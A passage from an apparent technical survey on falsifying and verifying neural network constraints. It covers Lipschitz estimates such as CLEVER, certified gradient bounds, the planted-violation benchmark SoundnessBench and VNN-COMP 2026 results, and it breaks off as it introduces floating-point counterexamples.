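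Boetius and Leue consider this fairness criterion too simple for practical use. A network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies it automatically, so no falsifier can find a violation. But such a network may still treat groups differently if another feature, such as a postcode, is closely related to the attribute.

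## Estimates and proven bounds of the steepest slope in a region

A search that finds no violation may still have missed one between the inputs it tried. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the region and a tested input satisfies the constraint with margin m, then no input in the region within m/L of it violates the constraint. Finding L is difficult because an estimate from the slopes at sampled inputs may be too low, and a proven upper bound, which covers every input, may be far too high.

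### What each number permits

Suppose a network has one input, and its output at a tested point is 0.6 below the limit. To clear the interval within 0.1 of that point, the tester needs L to be at most 6. Suppose also that the steepest of 1,000 sampled slopes is 4, a verifier proves that no slope exceeds 20, and the true Lipschitz constant, which is unknown, is 8.

With the sampled slope, m/L is 0.15 and the whole interval looks safe, but it may contain a violation because an output that rises with a slope of 8 would reach the limit after 0.075. The proven bound gives a sound guarantee, but it reduces m/L to 0.03 and leaves 70% of the interval unchecked.

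The sampled slope of 4 occurs at a real input, so the network breaks any Lipschitz bound K below 4. The proven bound shows that the network satisfies any K of 20 or more. For K = 10, neither number is enough to decide. More samples can raise the lower number and more computation can reduce the upper one, until K is no longer between them.

### CLEVER

In 2018, Weng and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on the choice of attack. Their method, CLEVER, estimates the Lipschitz constant around one image and converts it to a radius. To measure how far the image is from being classified as class j, it works as follows:

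1. Take g, the lead of the predicted class over class j in logits.
2. Draw 1,024 random inputs within a distance R of the image, compute the local slope of g at each, and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 batch maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the maxima and read off its upper end point, a.
5. Return g/a, computed with the lead at the original image, or R if that is smaller.

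For a score that covers every possible change of class, the method repeats these steps for each other class and takes the smallest result.

The fit in step 4 is there because the largest sampled slope is usually below the true maximum, by an unknown amount. It relies on the theorem about large samples that Hu and colleagues also used in their search for pairs. Since the slopes have a finite maximum, Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull distribution, the member of the family that suits a quantity with an upper limit:

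G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

The scale b and shape c describe how the maxima thin out towards a. Suppose the batch maxima cluster just below 4 and the fitted end point a is 4.2. If the lead at the image is 2.1, the score is 2.1/4.2 = 0.5.

The fitted end point lies above every sampled slope but can still be below the true maximum. It is therefore not a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant in either direction, whereas the largest sample is a proven lower bound. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, and the fit passed for nearly all images. That test compares the curve with the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a steep region that no sample reached.

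In a space with many dimensions, such a region can be wide. Inside a box with 3,072 dimensions, as for CIFAR-10 images, a smaller box with sides 99.5% as long contains about 0.00002% of the volume. The chance that at least one of 512,000 random inputs lands in it is about 10%. Nearly all the samples lie close to the surface of the larger box, and the fit extrapolates from them.

The experiments confirm that the score can be too high. Weng and colleagues ran two attacks on the same images, and any successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest change of class. On Inception-v3, a network for photographs, 25% of images had a score above the straight-line distance that one attack needed to reach the least likely class, and 15% had a score above the distance it needed to reach the runner-up. On two other networks for photographs, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues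 note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small.

On some small networks, the average score was larger than the average change an attack needed. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up as target, the score averaged 0.599 and the attack's change averaged 0.262, so at least some of those scores were too large to be safe distances. With distance measured as the largest change in any single input, no score for the three large networks exceeded an attack's distance, but the scores were much lower than the attacks' distances. ResNet-50 had an average score of 0.002, while an attack needed 0.012 for a random target class.

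Sampling gradients still worked much better than an older method by Wood and Zhang, which takes slopes between random pairs of inputs. On a convolutional network for MNIST, pair slopes gave an average radius of 9.9 for the least likely class, although the attack succeeded at only 2.4. Pair slopes do poorly here because, as described earlier, a random direction captures little of the slope in a space with 784 dimensions.

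### Goodfellow's staircase and the reply

The objection by Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." To prove the point, he takes any network g that is sensitive to its input and rounds the input first:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

With c = 255, this function rises in 255 equal steps between 0 and 1. The gradient of the combined network g(h(x)) is zero except at the jumps, which random samples almost surely miss. CLEVER would therefore return R, the highest possible score, as it would for a constant function, even though g is as sensitive as before.

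This first version is not a fair test, because CLEVER is only meant for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow ramp. If there is one input and the ramps take up a billionth of each step, all 512,000 samples land on flat parts with a probability of about 99.95%, but the slope on a ramp is a billion times that of g. A proven bound for the same network would be correct but useless for ruling out violations in a region, because it would have to be at least as large as the slope of the ramps.

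Goodfellow adds that every function on a computer is a step function, because numbers have finite precision. A sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at both ends, can be so close to its limit that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that a network's designer knows that it contains a staircase and can work around it. They run the input through the staircase as usual, but calculate the gradient as if the staircase had a slope of 1. They also compute slopes from the logits, which avoids the flat parts of softmax.

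The test used a 121-layer network that classifies photographs. One version first reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. With the runner-up class as target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with compression, so the staircase no longer inflated the score.

The reply deals with the staircase example but doesn't resolve the general objection, because the substitute gradient works only for a staircase that the tester knows about, and training could produce a narrow steep region anywhere in the weights. The corrected score is also not a safe distance for the network with the staircase. When a colour value crosses a step in the 3-bit version, it jumps by 32 levels out of 255, or about 0.125 if values run from 0 to 1. A tiny change in one colour value can therefore move the input to the rest of the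 network by more than 0.102. CLEVER remains usable as an estimate, and Luo and colleagues and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still include it among the ways to estimate a local Lipschitz constant.

The reply also contains a second formula for the radius, for smooth networks. If the lead at the image is γ, the slope there is b and the curvature is at most a, then the lead at a distance r is at least γ − br − ar²/2. This stays non-negative up to

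r = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a.

With γ = 1, b = 2 and a = 4, the second-order formula gives a radius of about 0.37. The first-order formula gives 0.25, because it has to assume the steepest slope in the whole neighbourhood, and the slope could reach 4 within a distance of 0.5. But Weng and colleagues estimate the curvature from samples too, so the second-order result has the same weakness as the first-order one. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order formula gave a higher score than the first-order one for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but a lower score for 76% when the target was random.

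### Estimates of how often a constraint fails

Random samples can also support claims about how common violations are. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability that a randomly drawn input has too many neighbours that break the constraint. It draws inputs from a program that generates realistic examples of each class, because most points in a box of images are noise. With enough draws, the estimate is within a chosen error of the true probability with a chosen confidence. By the standard inequality it uses, about 26,500 draws are enough for an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence.

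For each drawn input, the method also has to estimate the share of neighbours that violate the constraint, which may be one in ten million. Plain sampling would need about ten million neighbours to find one violation. Multi-level splitting works towards violations in stages. For example, the program might draw 1,000 neighbours, keep the 100 closest to a violation, and generate 1,000 new ones at least as close as those. The new ones then all lie in the closest tenth of neighbours. Seven such stages reach the closest ten-millionth with several thousand neighbours, plus the runs needed to generate them.

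This is too slow to repeat for every input, so Li and colleagues combine it with a faster estimate, based on their observation that the margins of nearby inputs roughly follow a bell curve. If the average margin is five standard deviations above zero, the bell curve implies that about 3 in 10 million nearby inputs violate the constraint.

Both techniques depend on the margin shrinking gradually towards a violation. If the margin is flat except for a narrow dip, inputs outside the dip give no sign of the violation. Even a correct estimate of a 0.1% violation rate means that violations exist, so it can't show that a constraint holds at every input.

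### Bounding the gradient over a whole box

To prove an upper bound on the slope, a verifier has to consider every gradient that occurs in the region. Shi and colleagues do this for the Clarke Jacobian, the set of gradients that also covers the kinks. Their method has four stages:

1. Bound the sum inside each hidden unit over the box.
2. If the sum is always positive, the unit's derivative is 1. If it is always negative, the derivative is 0. Otherwise, the derivative is an unknown number between 0 and 1.
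3. Go backwards through the layers as in backpropagation, but carry linear upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers.
4. Bound the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the local slope when distance is the largest change in any single input.

The small network from the earlier sections, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows why the third stage uses linear bounds. Over the whole unit box, the first unit's derivative is 1 except at one corner. The second unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, so its derivative is an unknown number u between 0 and 1. The gradient is therefore (1 + u, 1 − u). Bounding each entry separately gives an upper bound of 2 + 1 = 3 on the slope. If we keep u in the formula, it cancels and gives the exact slope, (1 + u) + (1 − u) = 2.

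In deeper networks, the unknown derivative u multiplies an uncertain quantity J from the later layers. Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. RecurJac, an earlier method, bounds the product uJ by the fixed range from −1.5 to 1.5. Shi and colleagues instead bound it between two sloping lines, 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. At J = −1, the product can't be more than 0. The upper line gives a bound of 0.25 there, compared with 1.5 for RecurJac. Shi and colleagues prove that no straight lines give tighter bounds, and that their method gives the same results as RecurJac if it uses RecurJac's fixed ranges.

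The table shows bounds averaged over the regions around 100 test images per dataset. The baseline is the simplest method, which multiplies together a norm for each layer. TinyImageNet is another collection of small photographs.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Sloping lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
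| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The sloping lines make RecurJac's bound 1.6 to 28 times smaller. However, RecurJac's own program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues recreated its bounds in their software. The largest network took a little over two minutes per image.

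Even the improved bounds are often too high to prove much. They limit how fast each logit can change, so the lead of one class over another can change twice as fast. If the lead is 10, the exclusion radius for the largest TinyImageNet network is 10/50,192, or about 0.0002. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is about a twentieth of one of the 255 brightness steps.

Branch and bound can reduce the bound further. Shi and colleagues split the problem at a hidden unit whose derivative is unknown. The unit is active in one half and inactive in the other, so each half has one fewer unknown. The overall bound is the higher of the two halves' bounds. They then repeat the split on the part with the highest bound. A minute of splitting reduced the bound from 688 to 397 on the fully connected MNIST network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 on the four-layer one.

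### Larger boxes give looser bounds

A global constraint requires a bound over the whole domain, but the bounds deteriorate as the box grows. Shi and colleagues measured this on a small network with 16 inputs and 64 units in each hidden layer:

| Largest change allowed per input | Exact method | RecurJac | Sloping lines | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
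| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | no result in 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | no result in 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

The exact method is by Jordan and Dimakis. The product of norms is 33.02 for this network whatever the size of the box, and a method based on convex optimisation gives 27.27. At a change of 0.2, both are lower than the bound from sloping lines without splitting, and the convex optimisation bound is also lower than the one with splitting. Each number is a proven upper bound, so a verifier can use the lowest, which on large boxes may not come from the most elaborate method.

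Shi and colleagues say that their method doesn't scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers on full-sized photographs, and that its bounds may be much looser when distance is measured in a straight line. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier bounds derivatives in the same way.

### Monotonicity on the Adult income data

Bounds on individual derivatives can also prove monotonicity. Shi and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 512 units in each hidden layer on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of the first 100 people in the test data, they varied one feature from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset and held the others fixed. If the lower bound on the derivative was positive along the whole range, the output for high income rose with that feature for that person. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved this.

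| Feature | RecurJac | Sloping lines |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a falling output for anyone. For the other 60% of people, the effect of age is undecided. The output may fall somewhere in the range, or the bounds may be too loose to rule that out. A gradient search along the range could resolve many of these cases, since a single negative derivative is a violation.

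Like the separate checks on COMPAS described earlier, these proofs cover only changes in one feature for people in the data. To prove the global constraint, a verifier would have to let all the features vary at once, which would loosen the bounds.

### Branch and bound with a known Lipschitz constant

With a proven Lipschitz constant, a simple procedure can decide whether the output stays within a limit over the whole domain, unless the output reaches the limit without breaking it. We test the centre of an interval and discard the interval if the exclusion radius m/L is at least half its width, because the interval then contains no violation. Otherwise, we split the interval in half and test both centres. If the output at any tested centre breaks the limit, that centre is a counterexample and the procedure stops.

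Take the network f(x) = 0.1 + 2x − 4ReLU(x − 0.7) on inputs from 0 to 1. Its output rises with a slope of 2 to a peak of 1.5 at x = 0.7 and then falls with a slope of −2, so L is 2. For a limit of 1.6, the procedure needs five tests:

| Interval | Output at centre | Margin | Radius | Half-width | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | Discard |
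| 0.5 to 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.250 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Discard |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.125 | Discard |

If the limit is 1.45, the seventh test, at 0.6875, returns 1.475 and finds a violation. If L were estimated at 0.5, the first test would have a radius of 0.7, and the procedure would wrongly declare the network safe. A bound that is too high never causes this error, but it slows the procedure. With L = 10, the proof for the limit of 1.6 takes 29 tests instead of five.

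This cost grows much faster in several dimensions. The function 1.5 − 2·max|xᵢ − 0.7| extends the same peak to any number of inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is still 2 if distance is the largest change in any single input. Each split now halves every side of a box, which creates 2ᵈ smaller boxes for d inputs. These are the numbers of tests for a limit of 1.6:

| Inputs | With L = 2 | With L = 10 |
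|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 2 | 9 | 161 |
| 5 | 65 | 49,409 |
| 10 | 2,049 | about 1.2 billion |

With the exact constant, the procedure needs 1 + 2ᵈ⁺¹ tests. For an MNIST image with 784 inputs, that is a 237-digit number, even though the function has a single peak and the procedure discards most boxes immediately. The procedure is therefore practical for a controller with a few inputs but not for images. A verifier can avoid many of the tests by computing a new slope bound for each smaller box, because the bounds get tighter as the boxes shrink.

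### From a violating point to a violating region

A counterexample in a ReLU network usually belongs to a region of violations, and it is often possible to calculate that region exactly. Within the linear region that contains the violating input, the sum inside every unit and the output are linear functions of the input. The violating inputs in this region are therefore those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

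- The sum inside each active unit is at least zero.
- The sum inside each inactive unit is at most zero.
- Each input is within its permitted range.
- The output is above the limit.

Together, the inequalities define a polytope. One of the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 hidden units and five inputs, has 311 inequalities. For a constraint on pairs of inputs, the same method works on a network made of two copies of the original.

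Suppose the small network must satisfy f ≤ 1.8 and a search has found a violation at (0.95, 0.3). Both units are active there, so the output is 2x₁. This formula holds wherever x₂ ≤ x₁ in the unit box, and it exceeds 1.8 when x₁ > 0.9. The polytope where both conditions hold covers 9.5% of the domain, and every input in it is a counterexample.

To extend the region, we check each side of the polytope. The region ends at the side where the output equals 1.8 and at the sides on the edge of the box. Across the remaining side, x₁ = x₂, the second unit switches off and the output becomes x₁ + x₂. The violating inputs there satisfy x₁ + x₂ > 1.8 and x₂ > x₁, and form a triangle that covers another 1% of the domain. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so if any point on the shared side has an output above the limit, the two polytopes form one connected violating region. Linear programming,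 a standard method for linear inequalities, can find such a point if one exists. A computer repeats these steps for each new polytope until there are no more to add.

The result is exact for the connected region around the first counterexample, but other regions may also violate the constraint. In a large network, a region may have more pieces than any program can list.

### Preimage approximation

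A verifier can cover many pieces at once by approximating the preimage, the set of all inputs whose outputs lie in a given range, here above the limit. It uses bound propagation to find two linear functions over a box, one never above the output and one never below it. The output exceeds the limit wherever the lower function does, so those inputs form a polytope that contains only violations. The output can exceed the limit only where the upper function does, so the polytope where the upper function exceeds the limit contains every violation in the box.

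In the small network, only the second unit is uncertain over the unit box. Its sum z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. Shi and colleagues describe the usual linear bounds for a ReLU, which here give an upper bound of (z + 1)/2 and allow any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 as a lower bound. If we choose z itself as the lower bound, then

2x₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5.

For the limit of 1.8, the lower function proves that all inputs with x₁ > 0.9 are violations, and these inputs make up 10% of the domain. The upper function shows that every violation lies where 3x₁ + x₂ > 2.6, a region that covers 30% of the domain. Violations actually make up 10.5% of the domain.

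Splitting the box brings the two closer. For x₁ up to 0.5, new bounds show that the output is at most 1.67, so this half contains no violations. For the other half, the upper function becomes (5x₁ + x₂ + 1)/3, and the area that may contain violations shrinks from 30% to 22% of the domain. Further splits would shrink this area again, but the number of boxes grows with the number of inputs, as it does for branch and bound with a Lipschitz constant.

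### Region-based analysis of a whole classifier

In *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) list all the regions of a classifier and look for suspicious ones, instead of starting from a counterexample. Because a ReLU network can have too many activation patterns to list, they designed an activation function that treats units in groups. In each layer, it doubles the values in the first group whose units are all positive, sets the first all-negative group to zero, and leaves the other groups unchanged.

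A layer with m groups has m² + m + 1 possible patterns. The paper's largest network for ordinary MNIST images has layers of 40 and 30 groups, which allow about 1.5 million combinations, whereas a ReLU network with the same 220 units would have up to 2²²⁰. The simpler network reached 95.45% accuracy, against 98.28% for an ordinary network of the same size. With the new function, a group's values can also double abruptly when they all become positive. The output can therefore jump and the network may have no Lipschitz constant, which is a drawback for slope methods.

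Each combination of pattern and predicted class gives one or more regions defined by linear inequalities. The program connects neighbouring regions of the same class and flags two kinds as likely to contain adversarial examples: small islands, which are cut off from the rest of their class, and narrow protrusions into another class. The user chooses what sizes count as small or narrow. On images of digits reduced to 4 × 4 pixels, the program found protrusions containing recognisable digits that the network misclassified as 2. On an artificial dataset with two inputs, it found the suspicious regions that are visible in a plot.

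Parts of this method rely on sampling, although Sun and colleagues call it verification. The program finds a region's neighbours by testing random points close to the region's sides, so it can miss a connection and count part of a large region as an island. It also estimates an island's centre and size from sampled points, so the estimated size can be too small or too large. A large region with the wrong class would pass the test, because the program checks only the size and shape of regions.

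## Tests against known violations and comparisons in competition

A falsifier's miss rate is the share of violated constraints for which it finds no counterexample. To measure it, a tester has to know which constraints the networks violate. Suppose a falsifier finds counterexamples to 40 out of 100 constraints, and verifiers prove that another 50 hold. The miss rate could then be anywhere from 0%, if the remaining ten constraints hold, to 20%, if the networks violate all ten.

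Errors in a verifier can go unnoticed when no one knows whether a constraint is violated. In a 2023 competition, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every constraint in a set about image classifiers. No other participant had found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to train networks with known violations.

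### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests local robustness in small classifiers with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and two classes. Zhou and colleagues plant a violation as follows:

1. Draw a random centre point and a random class for it. The region to check contains every input within ε of the centre, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5 and distance is the largest change in any single input.
2. Move every input up or down at random by 98% to 100% of ε. This gives a point close to a corner of the region.
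3. Train the network to put this point in the wrong class and the rest of the region in the right one.
4. Attack the trained network, and keep the region only if the attacks find no violation in it.

The two aims in step 3 conflict. One part of the loss raises the wrong class's score at the planted point until it leads by 0.01, and stops there because a larger lead makes the violation easier to find. The other part trains the network adversarially on weak points that PGD finds in the region. Correcting one weak point can bring back an earlier one, so the network also trains on the points PGD found in the last 300 rounds.

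For step 4, Zhou and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 random starts with 5,000 steps each, as well as AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The 26 networks had 260 regions with a planted violation. The attacks found a violation in 54 of these regions and missed the other 206 (79%).

| Type of network | Regions with a planted violation | Attacks found a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 120 | 14 |
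| Convolutional with average pooling | 40 | 20 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 40 | 9 |
| Convolutional, tanh | 20 | 2 |
| Convolutional, sigmoid | 20 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 |

These networks were trained to resist PGD, so the miss rate for ordinary networks may be much lower. But five million gradient steps per region usually missed the violation even in the fully connected networks, which have only ten inputs.

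The violations are hard to find because they are small. On one network with 25 inputs and an ε of 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was about 0.00026. A cube that extends this far from the planted point along each axis fills about 10⁻⁸² of the region's volume. The violation may extend further in some directions, but a random start is very unlikely to land in it. If the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the planted point, the lead falls to zero over that distance with an average slope of nearly 40. This steep stretch can be so short that gradients elsewhere in the region don't reveal it.

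Verifiers rarely found the 206 hidden violations either, with a limit of 100 seconds per region. The highest published rate for any type of network is 65%, by alpha-beta-CROWN on the two sigmoid networks. This is the average of 100% on a network with one hidden violation and 30% on a network with ten, so the tool found four of the 11.

The benchmark also showed that alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, had falsely reported proofs of constraints that networks with average pooling violate. An average pooling layer replaces each patch of an image with its mean, and a software library that both verifiers use wrongly treated the patches as always lying side by side. When two verifiers share code, their agreement is only weak evidence that a proof is correct. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

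Each network also has ten regions without a planted violation, and the attacks found no violations in them. On the networks with one convolutional layer, no verifier proved more than 47.5% of these regions safe.

### Logic formulas with known answers

SAT ReLU, a test set by Edoardo Manino, uses logic formulas to create constraints with known answers. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it contains 100 networks, each encoding a formula with 2 to 100 variables. A formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. A network violates its constraint exactly when its formula is satisfiable. Manino generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones.

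Each network has one hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable. The following construction has the same size. Each input lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output adds up

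ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all the variables. This term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so every input must be exactly 0 or 1.

This is a difficult problem for a gradient search. At the centre of the domain, where every input is 0.5, every clause unit is inactive and the first output is already 1. Only the second output has to change, and near the centre, following its gradient moves each variable to the nearer of 0 and 1, whatever the formula requires. The result is little better than a random guess, which makes each clause true with probability 7/8 and so satisfies 100 independent clauses about twice in a million attempts.

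SuperSimple, a tool that searches with PGD, found 34 of the 50 violations in the 2026 competition. Eight other tools found all 50. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, found 49. Its special mode for problems with binary inputs probably helped.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a constraint and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for an incorrect one, and scored zero for a timeout or "unknown". On each benchmark, the organisers scaled the points so that the best tool received 100. When tools disagreed, the organisers treated the constraint as violated if any tool had produced a valid counterexample, and as holding otherwise.

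Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the constraint by bound propagation, without splitting the problem into parts. If both fail, it reports "unknown". SuperSimple found violations in 1,007 instances, compared with 1,182 for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, and 355 for SobolBox. It was much further behind the winner in proofs, with 544 constraints proved against 1,982.

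The table shows the number of violated instances each tool found. A dash means that the tool has no results for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Instances | alpha-beta-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| CORA (small images) | 180 | 127 | 126 | – |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 45 | 0 | – |
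| TinyImageNet | 200 | 38 | 35 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | – |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 150 | 29 | 29 | – |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 24 | 24 | – |
| Collins RUL (aircraft parts) | 62 | 17 | – | 17 |
| cGAN (generated images) | 21 | 12 | – | 10 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 12 | – | 12 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Eleven others | 913 | 80 | 26 | 19 |

SuperSimple found 662 of its 1,007 violations on safeNLP, a benchmark that tests whether a small classifier gives the same answer to all the variants of a sentence. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345 violations and alpha-beta-CROWN found 520.

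SuperSimple found 175 fewer violations than alpha-beta-CROWN. Of that difference, 95 came from benchmarks for which SuperSimple has no results, and 61 came from SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, which were built to test verifiers. Only 19 came from the other benchmarks with results for both tools. PGD therefore found most of the known violations in networks not designed to hide them.

The SoundnessBench results came from a new version with two networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that every instance in the previous year's version contained a violation, so a claimed proof probably came from a bug. In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 constraints, which leaves at most 46 violations if those proofs are correct. Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose team also proposed the benchmark, found 45 violations,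 the runner-up Vibecheck found 39, and SuperSimple found none.

### SobolBox

SobolBox first tests points from a Sobol sequence, which covers a box more evenly than random points do. In one dimension, for example, the first eight points are the multiples of 1/8 from 0 to 7/8. If none of the points breaks the constraint, SobolBox selects the regions where the outputs were highest or lowest. It searches these regions with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate inputs towards the best ones found so far, and with L-BFGS-B, which Fischer and colleagues also used. It then searches around the best inputs with Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only the network's final decision.

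The 0.02-wide tent from the earlier section on slopes shows why this can work. The first 64 Sobol points are 1/64 apart, so at least one must land on the tent. The highest output at these points is 0.45, at the input 0.59375, and a local search from there can climb to the violation. But with ten inputs, even a Sobol sequence leaves large gaps.

SobolBox is gradient-free only in that it does not use backpropagation. Its optimizer, L-BFGS-B, needs gradients, which a black-box tool has to estimate from differences between outputs.

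On the 11 benchmarks for which SobolBox has results, it found 355 violations and alpha-beta-CROWN found 827. Almost the entire difference came from safeNLP. On the other ten, SobolBox found 152 and alpha-beta-CROWN found 165. Lack of time may explain much of SobolBox's poor result on safeNLP, where the limit was only 20 seconds, since it often took more than a minute on ACAS Xu.

SobolBox reports that the constraint holds if the range of outputs it has computed rules out a violation, although the true range may be wider. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited 204 of them as correct, including 115 on ACAS Xu.

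SobolBox received both of its penalties on the cGAN benchmark, where it reported ten violations, two fewer than the best tools. This is probably because it declared two violated constraints safe.

### Limits of the comparison

A search that finds more violations than another may still miss some that the other found. On ACAS Xu, alpha-beta-CROWN decided all 186 instances and found 47 violated. SuperSimple, which uses PGD, found 38 of these and SobolBox found 42. SobolBox must therefore have found at least four that SuperSimple missed, and SuperSimple may have found up to five that SobolBox missed. SobolBox's higher count fits earlier experiments by Shriver and colleagues, in which random fuzzing did better than gradient attacks on these networks.

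Counts can also reflect faults outside the search. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, had 955 incorrect results and no credited violations, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results, all on SAT ReLU. An incorrect result can be an invalid counterexample or a false proof, so these 14 don't necessarily mean that PGD failed. Most of the tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, ran on machines with GPUs, while SuperSimple and SobolBox used CPUs.

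Some benchmarks had excluded violations that PGD could find. For the vision transformers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team ran PGD with 1,000 starts of 100 steps each, removed every instance in which it found a counterexample, and drew 200 instances from the rest. No tool found a violation among these in 2026. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 constraints, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody had a counterexample, but Marabou's false proofs in 2023 were on a benchmark of the same kind. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

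The networks in the ml4acopf benchmark predict power flows in an electricity grid and calculate how far the prediction violates physical limits. The benchmark's designers used PGD to tune the constraints, adjusting the range of demand and the permitted violation depending on whether PGD easily found a counterexample. SuperSimple then found no violations, SobolBox found three and the best tools found six. The tuning had already removed violations that were easy for PGD, so these results don't fairly compare gradients with sampling.

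The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed instances that a simple verifier could prove, but deliberately kept some with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total. SuperSimple found 33 violations on this benchmark, as many as any other tool.

Most benchmarks check small regions around data points, so the totals are weak evidence of how well a tool searches a whole domain. One exception is a set of 12 instances that check safety certificates for controllers over every permitted state. SuperSimple and SobolBox both found all six known violations in this set, but the systems have only two to six state variables.

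### Monotonicity on ACAS Xu

The competition's extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for, included a new monotonicity benchmark. It has 50 instances on 31 networks based on ACAS Xu. A new version of the competition's file format allowed constraints that apply the same network more than once, as monotonicity requires.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found violations in all 50 instances, and CORA (the tool, not the image benchmark) found them in 47. NNV begins by testing a fixed number of sample inputs, so its success may mean that many of the violations were easy to find. SuperSimple and SobolBox have no results for this benchmark, so it doesn't show how well PGD does on its own. The benchmark also can't be used to evaluate how well the tools prove constraints, because none of its constraints hold.

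Ladner and colleagues published the results before they had received a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear in which inputs the network should be monotonic and over what ranges, or whether an aircraft would need this property to be safe.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Computers round after each calculation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different processors and programs add up a network's terms in different orders, so a violation margin close to zero at some input can be negative on one machine and positive on another.

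Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this effect to find violations that a verifier had ruled out. They worked with image classifiers and the verifier MIPVerify:

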